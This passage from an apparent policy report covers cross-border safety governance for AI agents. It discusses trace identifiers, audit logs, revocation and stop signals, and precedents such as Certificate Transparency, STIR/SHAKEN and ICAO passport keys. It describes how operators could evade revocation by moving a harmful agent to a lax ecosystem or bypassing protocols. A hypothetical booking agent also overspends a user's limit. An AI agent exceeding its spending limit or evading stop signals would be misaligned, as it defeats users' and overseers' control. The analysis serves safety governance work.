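Chinese officials have stated more ambitious aims. The GB/Z 185-2026 series will help to establish "full-process traceability mechanisms", according to China Daily/Xinhua's *Govt policy moves from past week* (2026), a summary on the Chinese government's website. SESEC reports that the Standardization Administration wanted the series to address weak traceability, among other problems.

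So far, the series mainly provides a reliable way to identify which agent acted. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bases traceability on each agent's unique identity code. This is an advantage over MCP, where a client can send any name. In a dispute, a Chinese regulator could use the code to find the agent's registration.

But although an identity code can help investigators find an agent's owner, it doesn't record what the agent has done. None of the seven parts is about audit records. The planned standard on auditing could fill this gap by specifying what a record must contain, how long a company must keep it and who may see it. If only Chinese regulators may see the records, agents would become much more traceable inside China but no more traceable from outside.

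### Where the ticket's trail breaks

Suppose both ecosystems use the common trace format, and the traveller insists that nobody asked her about the $540.

1. Her agent creates a trace identifier, saves it with her $500 limit, and sends it to the booking agent in ecosystem B along with the request.
2. B's server discards the identifier and creates a new one.
3. The booking agent calls the airline's MCP server under the new identifier and buys the ticket.
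4. The traveller complains. Her agent's record shows the limit, and her bank's shows the charge. The airline's record matches B's, but neither contains the identifier she has.

B's operators have good reasons for the second step. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests that services consider ignoring trace data from sources they don't trust, because an outsider could forge it to confuse their records. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations*, published by a company that sells monitoring software, goes further, advising against accepting such data from any client outside a service's trust boundary. OpenTelemetry also suggests withholding identifiers from external services, since they can reveal how a company's systems work. If ecosystem A's developers take that advice, the trace ends before the request reaches B.

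W3C's *Trace Context*, the standard that defines the identifier's format, requires a service that receives an identifier to pass one on, but lets it restart the trace with a new one for privacy reasons. Otherwise, a company further down the chain could connect several requests and work out who was behind them. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and asks companies to restart traces as rarely as possible. Companies will probably restart them most often between ecosystems that distrust each other.

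B can protect itself without losing the link. The monitoring company Datadog offers a setting that makes a service start its own trace but store a reference to the incoming one. B could do the same in its audit records. The two agents also share an A2A task ID, and the payment has a reference number, so a cooperative booking company could use these to find the purchase without the trace.

Cooperation is harder to replace than the identifier. B's operator may have kept no record of its agent's decisions, or may have a record that shows the operator's own mistake. If a gateway dropped the limit, the only evidence might be in the gateway's records, and Zheng and Zhang found that neither protocol's audit duties extend to a bridge. The same problem has arisen with web browsers and telephone networks, where some companies preferred not to leave records.

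### Public logs for web certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) is the most successful system of shared logs on the internet. Google engineers developed it after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 and issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have spotted the false one.

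Under CT, a certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which anyone can search. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate, usually within a day. The website sends the timestamps with its certificate, and the browser checks them. Site owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

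The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The operator calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of every entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this until one remains. Changing any entry would change that final fingerprint, which the operator has already signed and published. To prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular certificate, the operator needs to supply only about *log₂ n* fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

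None of this would have helped much if certificate authorities had ignored the logs. They took part because browsers began to penalize or refuse certificates that weren't in them.

| Browser maker | Which certificates had to be logged | From |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Chrome) | Extended-validation certificates, to keep their special display | January 2015 |
| Google (Chrome) | All newly issued public certificates | After April 30, 2018 |
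| Apple | All newly issued public certificates | After October 15, 2018 |
| Mozilla (Firefox on desktop) | Public certificates | February 2025 |

The first of these rules soon proved useful. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued an extended-validation certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec called it a test and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more in a few minutes of searching, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google could check Symantec's account against a record that Symantec didn't control, which the traveller can't do with the booking company.

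Firefox users benefited long before 2025, because authorities that wanted their certificates to work in Chrome had to log them anyway, so one dominant browser's requirement was enough. But CT had two advantages that agents lack. An authority logs a certificate once, before anyone relies on it, whereas an agent may take thousands of actions a day. Certificates are also public documents, though some companies still disliked CT because it published the names of their internal servers, and browser makers never adopted the proposals to hide those names. A public log of what people's agents buy, read and send would be far more intrusive.

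### Signed phone calls

Phone companies in the United States tried to make calls traceable by signing them. Criminals can easily fake the number a recipient sees, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by June 30, 2021. The company where a call begins attaches a signed statement with the calling number, the number called and the time.

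The statement also has a grade of A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means the company knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means only that the call entered the company's network at a known point. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can warn the recipient or block the call.

Many signatures are lost along the way because older telephone networks have no field for them. If a call passes through one old link, its signature disappears, even when the companies at both ends have modern equipment. TransNexus, a telecom software company, found that only around 40% of calls arrived signed in 2024, three years after the deadline. Its figures come from its own customers and may not match the whole country. Calls between the largest companies arrive signed much more often, because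 their networks mostly connect directly without older equipment.

The signature can be lost without anyone attacking it or deciding to remove it, and a gateway between agent protocols could lose a trace identifier in the same way.

National borders cause similar losses. The United States and Canada use the same technical standard, but each has its own authority that approves the issuers of signing certificates, so a signature from one country is useful in the other only if the two recognize each other's issuers. France built its own system, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in early 2024 not to introduce one for the time being. Since June 2023, the US company that brings in an unsigned foreign call showing an American number has had to sign it. That company can usually justify only a C, so the signature identifies where the call entered the US network rather than who made it.

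American regulators therefore also rely on traceback. An industry group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and so on back towards the source. Each company keeps its own records and answers only about the call in question. Since January 2024, American companies have had to answer within 24 hours.

Traceback has some reach abroad. US phone companies are not allowed to accept calls with American numbers directly from a foreign company that isn't in an FCC database, and companies in the database must commit to answering traceback requests. A foreign company that never answers can be removed from the database and lose access to American customers. That threat would have little effect on a Chinese booking company with no American customers.

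### Legal duties to keep records

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, even if their protocol does not. Companies that provide or use these systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

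The Act probably wouldn't help with the $540 ticket, because a booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. It would cover an agent that rejected the traveller's job application, and would require the provider to show its logs to an authority that gives a reason for asking. But it doesn't require the logs to follow a common format, carry a trace identifier from another ecosystem or be tamper-evident.

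China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. It was written with security incidents in mind, so the logs might record that two servers exchanged data but not what an agent decided. Both ecosystems may therefore hold some record of a transaction, but in forms that are hard to match.

### Sending records across a border

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives companies several ways to send personal data abroad, including a government security assessment and a standard contract filed with the authorities. In March 2024, China's internet regulator exempted many ordinary transfers from these procedures, including transfers of data needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight or hotel booking. A Chinese booking company could therefore send the traveller her ticket, receipt and price without much trouble.

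Its full audit log is different because it might contain other customers' data, or details of the agent's internal decisions that aren't needed to deliver a ticket. If an American court or police force asked for the log, a stricter rule would apply, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. So tracing an agent's actions across the border is most likely to fail in serious cases, where the police or a court need the records.

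European law has similar limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that sends personal data outside Europe must ensure the data stays protected to a European standard, unless an exception applies. The EU has not recognized Chinese law as offering such protection, so companies have to provide their own safeguards. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had let staff in China view European users' data without showing that the data was adequately protected. TikTok appealed.

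The transfers in the TikTok decision consisted of remote access, so a European company that keeps its logs in Frankfurt but lets an auditor in Shanghai access them must still follow the transfer rules. The GDPR also limits when European companies may obey a foreign court's demand for personal data.

Both countries' data laws give people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so the traveller's own request could succeed even though officials would refuse one from a foreign regulator. She would still have to find the right company, and she couldn't tell whether its answer was complete.

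### Sharing proofs instead of logs

The privacy objection to shared logs is strongest for agents because their records reveal so much. A full week's log from one person's agent could include her travel plans, medical appointments, messages and spending. Companies would also worry that rivals could learn their prices and suppliers. A government that could search such logs would have a powerful surveillance tool, which may be part of why "full-process traceability" appeals to some officials.

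Companies can reduce the exposure by keeping the records at home and sharing only fingerprints of them. Applied to the ticket, this would work as follows:

1. The booking company writes a record of the purchase, including the limit it received and any approval.
2. It adds a long random number to the record and calculates a fingerprint of the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely records and test whether their fingerprints match.
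3. It sends the fingerprint to the traveller's agent at the time of the purchase, or to a log that it doesn't control.
4. If there is a dispute, it discloses the record and the random number, and the traveller's side recalculates the fingerprint. Any change to the record since the purchase would produce a different result.

The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about her trip, so it could probably cross a border much more easily than the record. WhatsApp and Apple have used a related technique since 2023 to log their messaging users' encryption keys. People can check the keys without the companies publishing a directory of who uses the service.

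But a fingerprint proves only that the record hasn't changed. If the booking agent falsely recorded that the traveller had approved $540, the fingerprint would still match. Her own agent would need a matching record of every approval she gave, ideally with her signature on each one, so that the booking company couldn't invent an approval. The booking company could also refuse to disclose anything, which would look suspicious but wouldn't show what happened.

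Gateways can also pass on less data while keeping actions traceable. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes an MCP gateway that can withhold user information from outside servers but still send the trace identifier. Combined with a system like traceback, this would let an investigator in ecosystem A request information from ecosystem B about one transaction without seeing anyone else's.

The remaining difficulty is getting B to take part. Browsers could refuse an unlogged certificate before any harm occurred. The nearest equivalent for the ticket would be a payment company that withheld the money until it received a fingerprint of the booking company's record. That would cover purchases, but not actions such as deleting a file or sending a message.

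## Which safety properties need worldwide agreement?

Few safety properties need nearly worldwide agreement. The clearest cases are revoking an agent that can move between ecosystems and preventing a banned agent from returning under a new identity. One operator can confine an agent alone, two parties can authenticate each other, and a few large companies can make most of an ecosystem keep logs or drop weak protocol versions. These cases differ in whose effort determines how well the protection works, a question economists have studied since the 1980s.

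### Weakest link, sum and best shot

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities, in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied all three to the reliability of computer systems.

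Varian illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of the wall may depend on the builders' combined work. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the height there matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

Suppose *xᵢ* is the share of services in ecosystem *i* that honour a stop signal, and *wᵢ* is that ecosystem's share of all agent traffic. The three rules are then:

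*weakest link: protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

*weighted sum: protection = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

*best shot: protection = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to his article also used a weighted sum, but its weights depend on each contribution's rank by size. Traffic shares are better weights for agents because they reflect how often an agent would turn up in each ecosystem.

Take three ecosystems, with invented figures:

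| Ecosystem | Share of traffic | Services that honour a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 90% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

An issuer now revokes a harmful agent's credential. If the agent can't choose where it goes, perhaps because it only follows customers' requests, the chance that a service refuses it is the weighted sum:

*0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 82.5%*

If the agent's operator can send it to any of the three ecosystems, the operator picks C, and protection falls to 40%. If one ecosystem's effort protects all three, protection is 95%. For example, if every purchase went through payment companies in A, those companies could block the agent's payments in any ecosystem.

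Even 40% may be too optimistic, because that figure is based on an operator who chooses an ecosystem but then encounters its services at random. An operator who could tell which services ignored stops would use only those, and the revocation would have no effect.

The three rules also give different advice on what to improve.

| Change | Weakest link | Weighted sum | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
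| None | 40% | 82.5% | 95% |
| C improves from 40% to 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| A improves from 95% to 100% | 40% | 85% | 100% |

If engineers in A perfected their own services, it would make no difference against an agent that moves to C, but it would help a little against one that stays where it is, because A carries half the traffic.

In most real cases, some harmful agents can move and others can't. If half can move, average protection is midway between 40% and 82.5%, or about 61%. Protection therefore depends heavily on how easily agents can move, which nobody seems to have measured.

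### Who sets the level

In Varian's model, each participant weighs the benefit of a reliable system against the cost of working on it. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how much work everyone does, since nobody gains by doing more. Under the sum rule, the participant with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free ride. When participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have higher costs than anyone already in it.

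Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest links. He found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, because anyone who contributes less also lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and strongly confirmed it. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot.

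The two views are compatible. Parties with similar stakes have a good reason to match each other's effort, but that reason weakens when one of them has much less to lose. The stakes are probably unequal when an agent runs away. If it buys tickets nobody asked for, the traveller in ecosystem A bears the loss, while the booking service in C makes the sales. Unless the service has to refund her, it gains almost nothing by honouring the stop.

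According to Varian, making one party pay for every failure isn't enough to change this in the weakest-link case. Courts would need a negligence rule, under which anyone who falls below a set standard of care pays for the others' losses. A traveller would find it hard to use such a rule against a company in another country.

### Why early adopters gain little

Even a protection that everyone wants can fail to spread. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled the problem. Each user pays a cost to adopt a security protocol, and the benefit depends on who else has it. User *i* adopts only if

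*bᵢ(A) > cᵢ*

where *A* is the set of adopters including that user, *bᵢ(A)* is the benefit to the user, and *cᵢ* is the cost. If the first adopters would lose money, nobody starts, even when a large group would gain by adopting together. Once enough people have joined, adoption reaches a tipping point and continues without outside help.

Authentication has another drawback. As with unsigned Agent Cards, a service can't tell whether an unsigned message is forged. Accepting unsigned messages gives up the protocol's main benefit, but rejecting them cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted it, which for a booking service could mean a whole ecosystem of customers.

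Ozment and Schechter list several remedies. A government or industry body can require everyone to adopt the protocol, or just enough users to reach the tipping point. Developers can bundle it with something people already want. A large organization can adopt it internally, several groups can adopt it together, or someone can subsidize the cost.

These remedies have a mixed record. Secure Shell (SSH), which lets an administrator control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, largely replaced an unencrypted tool called telnet. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, found that SSH's benefits depended little on how many other people used it. It did the same job as telnet and was easier to use. Organizations mostly used SSH to reach their own servers, so they got nearly all the benefit without persuading outsiders to adopt it.

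HTTPS needed outside pressure to spread. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, which worked for shops and banks but didn't make wider adoption self-sustaining. In 2006, there were fewer than 300,000 web server certificates, compared with 40 million .com domain names.

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the Domain Name System, had an even harder start. It took more than a decade and several revisions to develop, and Yang, Osterweil and colleagues found that its deployment was still at an early stage afterwards. The slow deployment was a particular loss because Ozment and Schechter had hoped domain owners would use DNSSEC to announce, in a signed record, that they always authenticate their messages. Receivers could then have rejected unsigned messages from those domains while still accepting them from others.

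*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), an Internet Architecture Board document, draws similar lessons from other changes to the internet. Transitions are easiest when the people who bear the costs also get the benefits, and when a party gains by changing alone. Planners should set out each party's incentives, the conditions for moving to the next phase, a way to measure success, and a fallback. They also need to limit how long old and new protocols run side by side, because attackers can choose the weaker one while both are available.

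Competitors may delay a change because they fear losing customers to each other. Thaler suggests that an independent organization can persuade them to make it at the same time, as the Internet Society did when companies switched on IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Browser makers acted together in much the same way when they removed old TLS versions.

Revocation between ecosystems meets neither of Thaler's conditions for an easy transition. A service that checks for foreign revocations pays for the checks and turns away customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. It also gains nothing from checking until foreign issuers publish their revocations.

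### Four groups of safety properties

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues make a simpler version of this distinction. They note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them, while tools that let a person supervise an agent help immediately, even if few people adopt them. They leave further ranking to later work. The table extends their distinction to eight properties.

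| Safety property | Who has to act | Support for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | The agent's operator | Observed on phones |
| The user's confirmation | The company that runs the user's agent | Inference |
| Mutual authentication | The two parties | Observed in web encryption |
| Spending limits | The parties to the payment | Inference |
| Refusal of weak versions | A few gatekeepers in each ecosystem | Measured on the web |
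| Logging | A few gatekeepers in each ecosystem | Observed for web certificates, inference for agents |
| Revocation of an agent that can move | Nearly every ecosystem | Measured for stolen phones, though with other possible causes |
| One identity per agent | Nearly every ecosystem | Inference |

All the observations and measurements come from older technologies, so even the best-supported placements assume that companies will treat agents much as they treated websites, emails and phones.

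### Local protections

Sandboxing means running an agent in a confined environment so that its mistakes can't affect other systems. The operator controls that environment and doesn't need a foreign company's consent. Similarly, Android phones in China lost Google's services but kept the barriers between apps, because those barriers were in the shared code on each phone.

A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the traveller's agent has permission to send messages and spend money, restricting its file access doesn't make those actions safer.

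User confirmation doesn't need worldwide agreement either when the user's own agent takes the final step. That agent can show the traveller the $540 price and wait for her approval, whatever protocol the booking agent uses. But if the booking agent makes the payment, she relies on it to ask her first. This classification is an inference from how the protocols work, and no historical case tests it well. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore approval requests that come too often, which agreement between ecosystems wouldn't fix.

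Chan and colleagues count rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, among the tools that help immediately. This holds when an agent changes its own operator's files. But undoing an airline ticket purchase requires the airline's agreement, and merchants may resist refunds that make their sales harder to predict.

### Protections between two parties

Two parties can authenticate each other without worldwide agreement. New versions of TLS, for example, protected ordinary connections as soon as both the browser and the website supported them.

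With agents, the parties may trust different identity issuers, but signed requests can partly avoid this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends. Any service that receives a request can check that it came from the agent. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, verifies signed agents against published keys instead of relying on an identity provider.

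A published key shows that the same agent, or at least the same key holder, has returned, but not who will pay if something goes wrong. A booking service might reasonably accept a key alone for questions about flights but ask for a credential from a recognized issuer before it sells a ticket.

Spending limits are harder because the two sides have to agree on what a limit means. Thaler observes that engineers can often translate between different formats without loss, but almost never between different meanings. A gateway can easily rename a field called "budget" to "maximum price", but it can't easily reconcile a protocol in which a $500 limit includes taxes with one in which it doesn't.

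Chains of agents also turn an agreement between two parties into a series of agreements. If each handover preserves the limit with probability *p*, and the handovers are independent, the chance that it survives *k* of them is:

*pᵏ*

If each handover preserves a spending limit 95% of the time, the limit survives five handovers only 77% of the time. Signed phone calls lose their signatures in much the same way. A signed mandate sent directly to the payment company avoids most of the handovers, so spending limits need the fewest participants when the company that moves the money enforces them.

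### Protections that need a few gatekeepers

Of the safety properties, refusing weak protocol versions has the best historical evidence that it can work without worldwide agreement. A few browser makers ended the use of old TLS versions for most web users while more than half of servers still supported them.

Chrome's rules similarly got certificate authorities to record web certificates in public logs. It is less certain that gatekeepers could do the same for agents, because agents' actions are private and far more numerous than certificates. Bulk email shows another limit of gatekeepers' rules, since senders complied by publishing policies that requested no action against messages that failed authentication.

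A gatekeeper usually has no power outside its ecosystem, so each ecosystem would need its own gatekeeper. In the worked example, gatekeepers in A and B would cover 80% of traffic even if C didn't take part. That coverage would work well for logging, because each extra record helps an investigator, but poorly for stopping an agent that could move to C.

Separate gatekeepers would still need to ask for records that investigators can match. Encouragingly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent decided. Examples include the EU AI Act and a Chinese framework that directs operators to keep logs of system and user activity.

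Rules are converging on keeping logs, but the case that they are converging on tamper evidence is less convincing. The EU and Chinese provisions that the report quotes call for logs but don't require later changes to be detectable. The report also makes whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across organizations. But there may be no such operator when the traveller's agent hires a stranger's agent in another ecosystem.

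### Protections that need nearly everyone

Revocation needs worldwide agreement only when an agent can move between ecosystems. A bank and an issuer can handle revocation between them if the credential works only at that bank. But if an operator can take the same agent to another ecosystem, how much harm it can still do depends on which services ignore the revocation.

Stolen phones are the closest test of the weakest-link rule. Most phones stolen in London end up abroad, as the rule would predict, though high resale prices could also explain some of this.

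Internet routing is another example. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, but BGP can't verify these announcements. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube inside the country accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide, as Chan and colleagues recount. Networks have been slow to adopt a version of BGP that can verify announcements. A worldwide stop signal would be similarly dangerous if services obeyed it without checking who sent it.

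"Unique identity" can mean that no two agents share an identifier, or that no agent has two identities. Only the second, which is harder to achieve, needs worldwide agreement. Issuers can avoid shared identifiers by putting their own name in front of each number, as countries do with telephone codes. But while China's registration service can give each agent one code, its records don't show whether the same agent also has a credential from an American issuer.

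The second kind is especially difficult with software because an operator can copy it. Even a single worldwide registry would have to decide whether an updated model with the same tools was still the same agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking agents to a person or company that can answer for them, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Banning the operator would then cover every copy it runs, but issuers everywhere would have to check the operator's identity. Otherwise, a banned operator could apply to another issuer, as Russian website owners did when they lost their foreign certificates.

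Good design can reduce how much agreement a safety property needs. If a credential issued by a service in another ecosystem always expires when the original does, the two parties can limit the damage from a missed revocation without worldwide agreement. Payment companies can block purchases in several ecosystems at once. Neither method stops an operator from starting again with a new identity, so some wider agreement is still necessary.

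### Would agreement settle at the lowest level?

Critics of a worldwide standard could argue that the least interested government or company would set its terms. Varian's model supports this argument, because when participants in a weakest-link system act one after another, none has any reason to do more than the one who cares least. If ecosystem C will accept only a 24-hour deadline for honouring revocations, negotiators may settle on 24 hours for everyone.

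Services can still exceed a low minimum, though. Those in A could respond within five minutes, which would protect people there from agents that stay in A. But companies might treat the minimum as enough, as many domain owners did with email authentication. This is a good reason to keep the list of worldwide requirements short and leave out local and two-party protections.

Agreement can also raise the level of effort. A weakest-link system has many stable outcomes, from no effort up to the most that the least interested participant would choose. Participants can get stuck near the bottom because each expects the others to do little. Varian notes that a legal standard of care gives everyone the same target and helps them settle on the best of these outcomes. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) similarly shows that self-enforcing arrangements between countries can leave everyone better off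 when the weaker contributions count most.

Such an agreement can't push the least interested participant beyond what it would willingly do. Going further would require payments or penalties.

### Would one standard fail everywhere at once?

Shared systems can spread mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns about correlated failures and recommends tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. If every ecosystem used the same revocation software, one flaw could disable the mechanism for stopping agents in all of them.

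But diversity doesn't always help. Suppose three ecosystems each write their own revocation software, and each program has an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all three fail is one in a million, compared with one in a hundred if they share a single program. The chance that at least one fails, however, rises to:

*1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%*

Separate programs are safer against a total collapse when an agent can't move, but they roughly triple the risk from an agent that can move to wherever the stop has failed. The objection is therefore strong for protections that follow the sum or best-shot rule and weak for revoking mobile agents, where the case for worldwide agreement is strongest.

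Ecosystems can also agree on a rule without sharing software. Apple and Google wrote separate programs for the same message encryption standard. A flaw in one company's code wouldn't necessarily affect the other's, but a flaw in the standard would affect both.

### Agents that don't use the protocols

Protocol rules bind only the agents that use the protocol. Yang and colleagues compare protocols with other ways agents act, including ordinary programming interfaces, graphical interfaces designed for people, and web browsers. The traveller's agent could buy her ticket by filling in the form on the airline's website, without sending any MCP or A2A messages.

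This limits what even perfect agreement could achieve. If 20% of agents' actions bypassed the protocol and had no other safeguard, a stop that 95% of protocol services honoured would cover only 76% of actions. Those who most want to avoid the stop would be the most likely to leave the protocol, so the stop could be much less effective against them.

Chan and colleagues describe the same weakness in "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from people's. Monitoring a channel misses every agent that doesn't use it. They suggest attracting agents to the channels by offering faster responses and fewer limits than websites designed for people. In early 2025, agents still had trouble with ordinary websites, which gave the channels an advantage, but Chan and colleagues warned that it might not last.

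Some checks apply however an agent connects to a service. A bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the traveller's limit whether the order came through A2A or a web form, and an airline can require a login in both cases. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can also shut it down without using a protocol. Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to control, because no intermediary company can monitor or stop them.

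## Can rival ecosystems agree on shared safety rules?

Rival ecosystems can probably agree on a few narrow safety rules, because rival governments already cooperate on checking passports. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all belong to a directory that helps border officers check the digital signatures in passports from other member countries. Wider agreement looks much less likely. China tried to impose its own security standard for wireless networks and backed down in 2004. Its July 2026 proposal on agents doesn't mention revocation, stop signals or audit logs.

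### A standard imposed through market access

A government with a large market can order every company that sells there to follow its standard. China tried this with WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a security system for wireless networks. Gao (2008) writes in *WAPI* that the project began because China's information industry ministry wanted something safer than the encryption in early Wi-Fi, which was easy to break.

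China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. That November, regulators banned the production, import and sale of wireless equipment that didn't meet the standard, but later gave foreign companies until June 1, 2004 to comply. The government treated WAPI's encryption algorithm as a state secret and licensed it to only eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign manufacturers had to make a production agreement with one of the eleven, which might be a competitor, and feared having to reveal their own designs.

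Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced they would not sell affected products in China after May 31, according to Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). In March 2004, three senior US officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, complained to China's vice premiers that the WAPI rule set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. China had no good substitute for the foreign chips. By April, only one Chinese computer maker had certified WAPI products, and its access points were expensive and didn't work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

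On April 21, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, giving up its main demand. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization.

China then asked ISO to adopt WAPI, and the two sides fought over procedure for almost two years. The United States denied visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida, and the organizers of the next meeting took WAPI off the agenda. China Daily (2005) reported that Chinese delegates blamed "international monopoly forces". In March 2006, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for a rival standard from the engineering association IEEE. Some of WAPI's opponents said they couldn't rule out a back door in an algorithm they hadn't seen. China appealed, calling the process unfair, and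 some ISO members also noticed intense lobbying by IEEE.

Secrecy and forced licensing seem to have hurt WAPI more than any known weakness in its encryption. China has since published the encryption algorithm, and ISO added it to its standard ciphers in 2021 as SM4. China also had more success with a milder rule in 2009, when its industry ministry began requiring phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI too. Foreign phone makers complied because they could keep Wi-Fi.

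A compulsory Chinese identity code for agents could resemble either rule. If foreign agents could carry the code and still use MCP or A2A, most companies would probably accept it. If China also required its own protocol for messages and tools, the rules would be closer to the 2003 ban. But the earlier outcome would be harder to repeat because Chinese companies now have their own models and cloud services.

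### How rival states check each other's passports

Countries can recognize each other's credentials without trusting each other's governments. The issuing country digitally signs the holder's details on an electronic passport's chip, and a border officer elsewhere needs that country's public key to check the signature. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a Public Key Directory where each member uploads its own keys and downloads everyone else's.

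A shared directory also saves a lot of work. If *n* members had to exchange keys in pairs, the number of exchanges would be:

*n(n − 1) / 2*

Connecting every pair of the 110 members would take 5,995 bilateral arrangements. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026), from the German company that ran the directory for a decade, describes such arrangements as complex and error-prone.

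The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, all of which had chosen to join and pay a fee (ICAO, 2026). The United States joined in 2007, China in 2008, Russia in 2012 and Iran in 2014. ICAO lists both the United States and China as board members. The participants didn't need a new treaty. The directory operates under a memorandum on participation and cost sharing, according to ICAO's *PKD Governance*.

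Membership commits a country to very little. A border officer can still refuse entry to a traveller whose passport has a valid signature. Kazakhstan has been a member since 2008. Its passport key can be used to verify only Kazakh passports, unlike the government web certificates that browser makers later blocked.

A country can join the directory without using it. ICAO warns that an electronic passport has little advantage over an ordinary one if nobody authenticates the chip. For years after the United States joined, its border officers couldn't fully verify passport signatures. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to fix this in 2010, but a year later its officials said they lacked the resources, and the congressional watchdog GAO eventually closed its recommendation as "not implemented". The checks began more than a decade after the country joined, and nearly five years after a senator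 had asked for them, according to *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

More than 80 of ICAO's 193 member states haven't joined the directory, and in 2026 ICAO was urging existing participants to make full use of it. An agreement on agents could easily turn out the same way, with many governments signing up but few businesses checking credentials.

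Agents would also be harder to cover than passports. Governments broadly agree on who may issue a passport, but nobody has settled who may issue an agent's credential. Government officers check passports at borders, but private companies would do most of the checks on agents, and ICAO lists private companies' use of its data as only a pilot project. An agent's credential may also need to stop working within minutes.

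### Who could put pressure on both sides?

In 2004, foreign chip makers had the kind of power over China's wireless market that browser makers have over certificate authorities. No company now seems to have that much power over both agent ecosystems, because each ecosystem has its own platforms and most of its customers at home.

MCP's maintainers come closest to having influence in both ecosystems. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records Yanmei Liu of Alibaba saying at a July meeting that the company was deploying MCP. If the official software kits enforced stricter checks by default, companies in both ecosystems would get them with an ordinary update. But MCP is open source, so a company that disliked a check could remove it from its own copy. Safer defaults would therefore help guard against careless development, but would do little about a company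 or government that objected to the rule.

### China's proposal of July 17, 2026

China's internet regulator presented a "global cooperation initiative" on agents at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua lists ten headings, ranging from research and shared infrastructure to digital skills. The regulator wants countries to develop open, transparent and non-discriminatory international standards with broad participation, and to recognize compatible standards for interfaces, protocols, the meaning of data and the steps in a process. The stated aim is to avoid technical barriers and divided ecosystems.

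The regulator calls for a governance framework that covers an agent's whole life cycle. It says developers should consider safety and ethics when they design, deploy and maintain agents, take account of agents' effects on cybersecurity, and release them responsibly. It also says connections between agents must never cross a "safety bottom line" or a red line of human dignity, but it defines neither.

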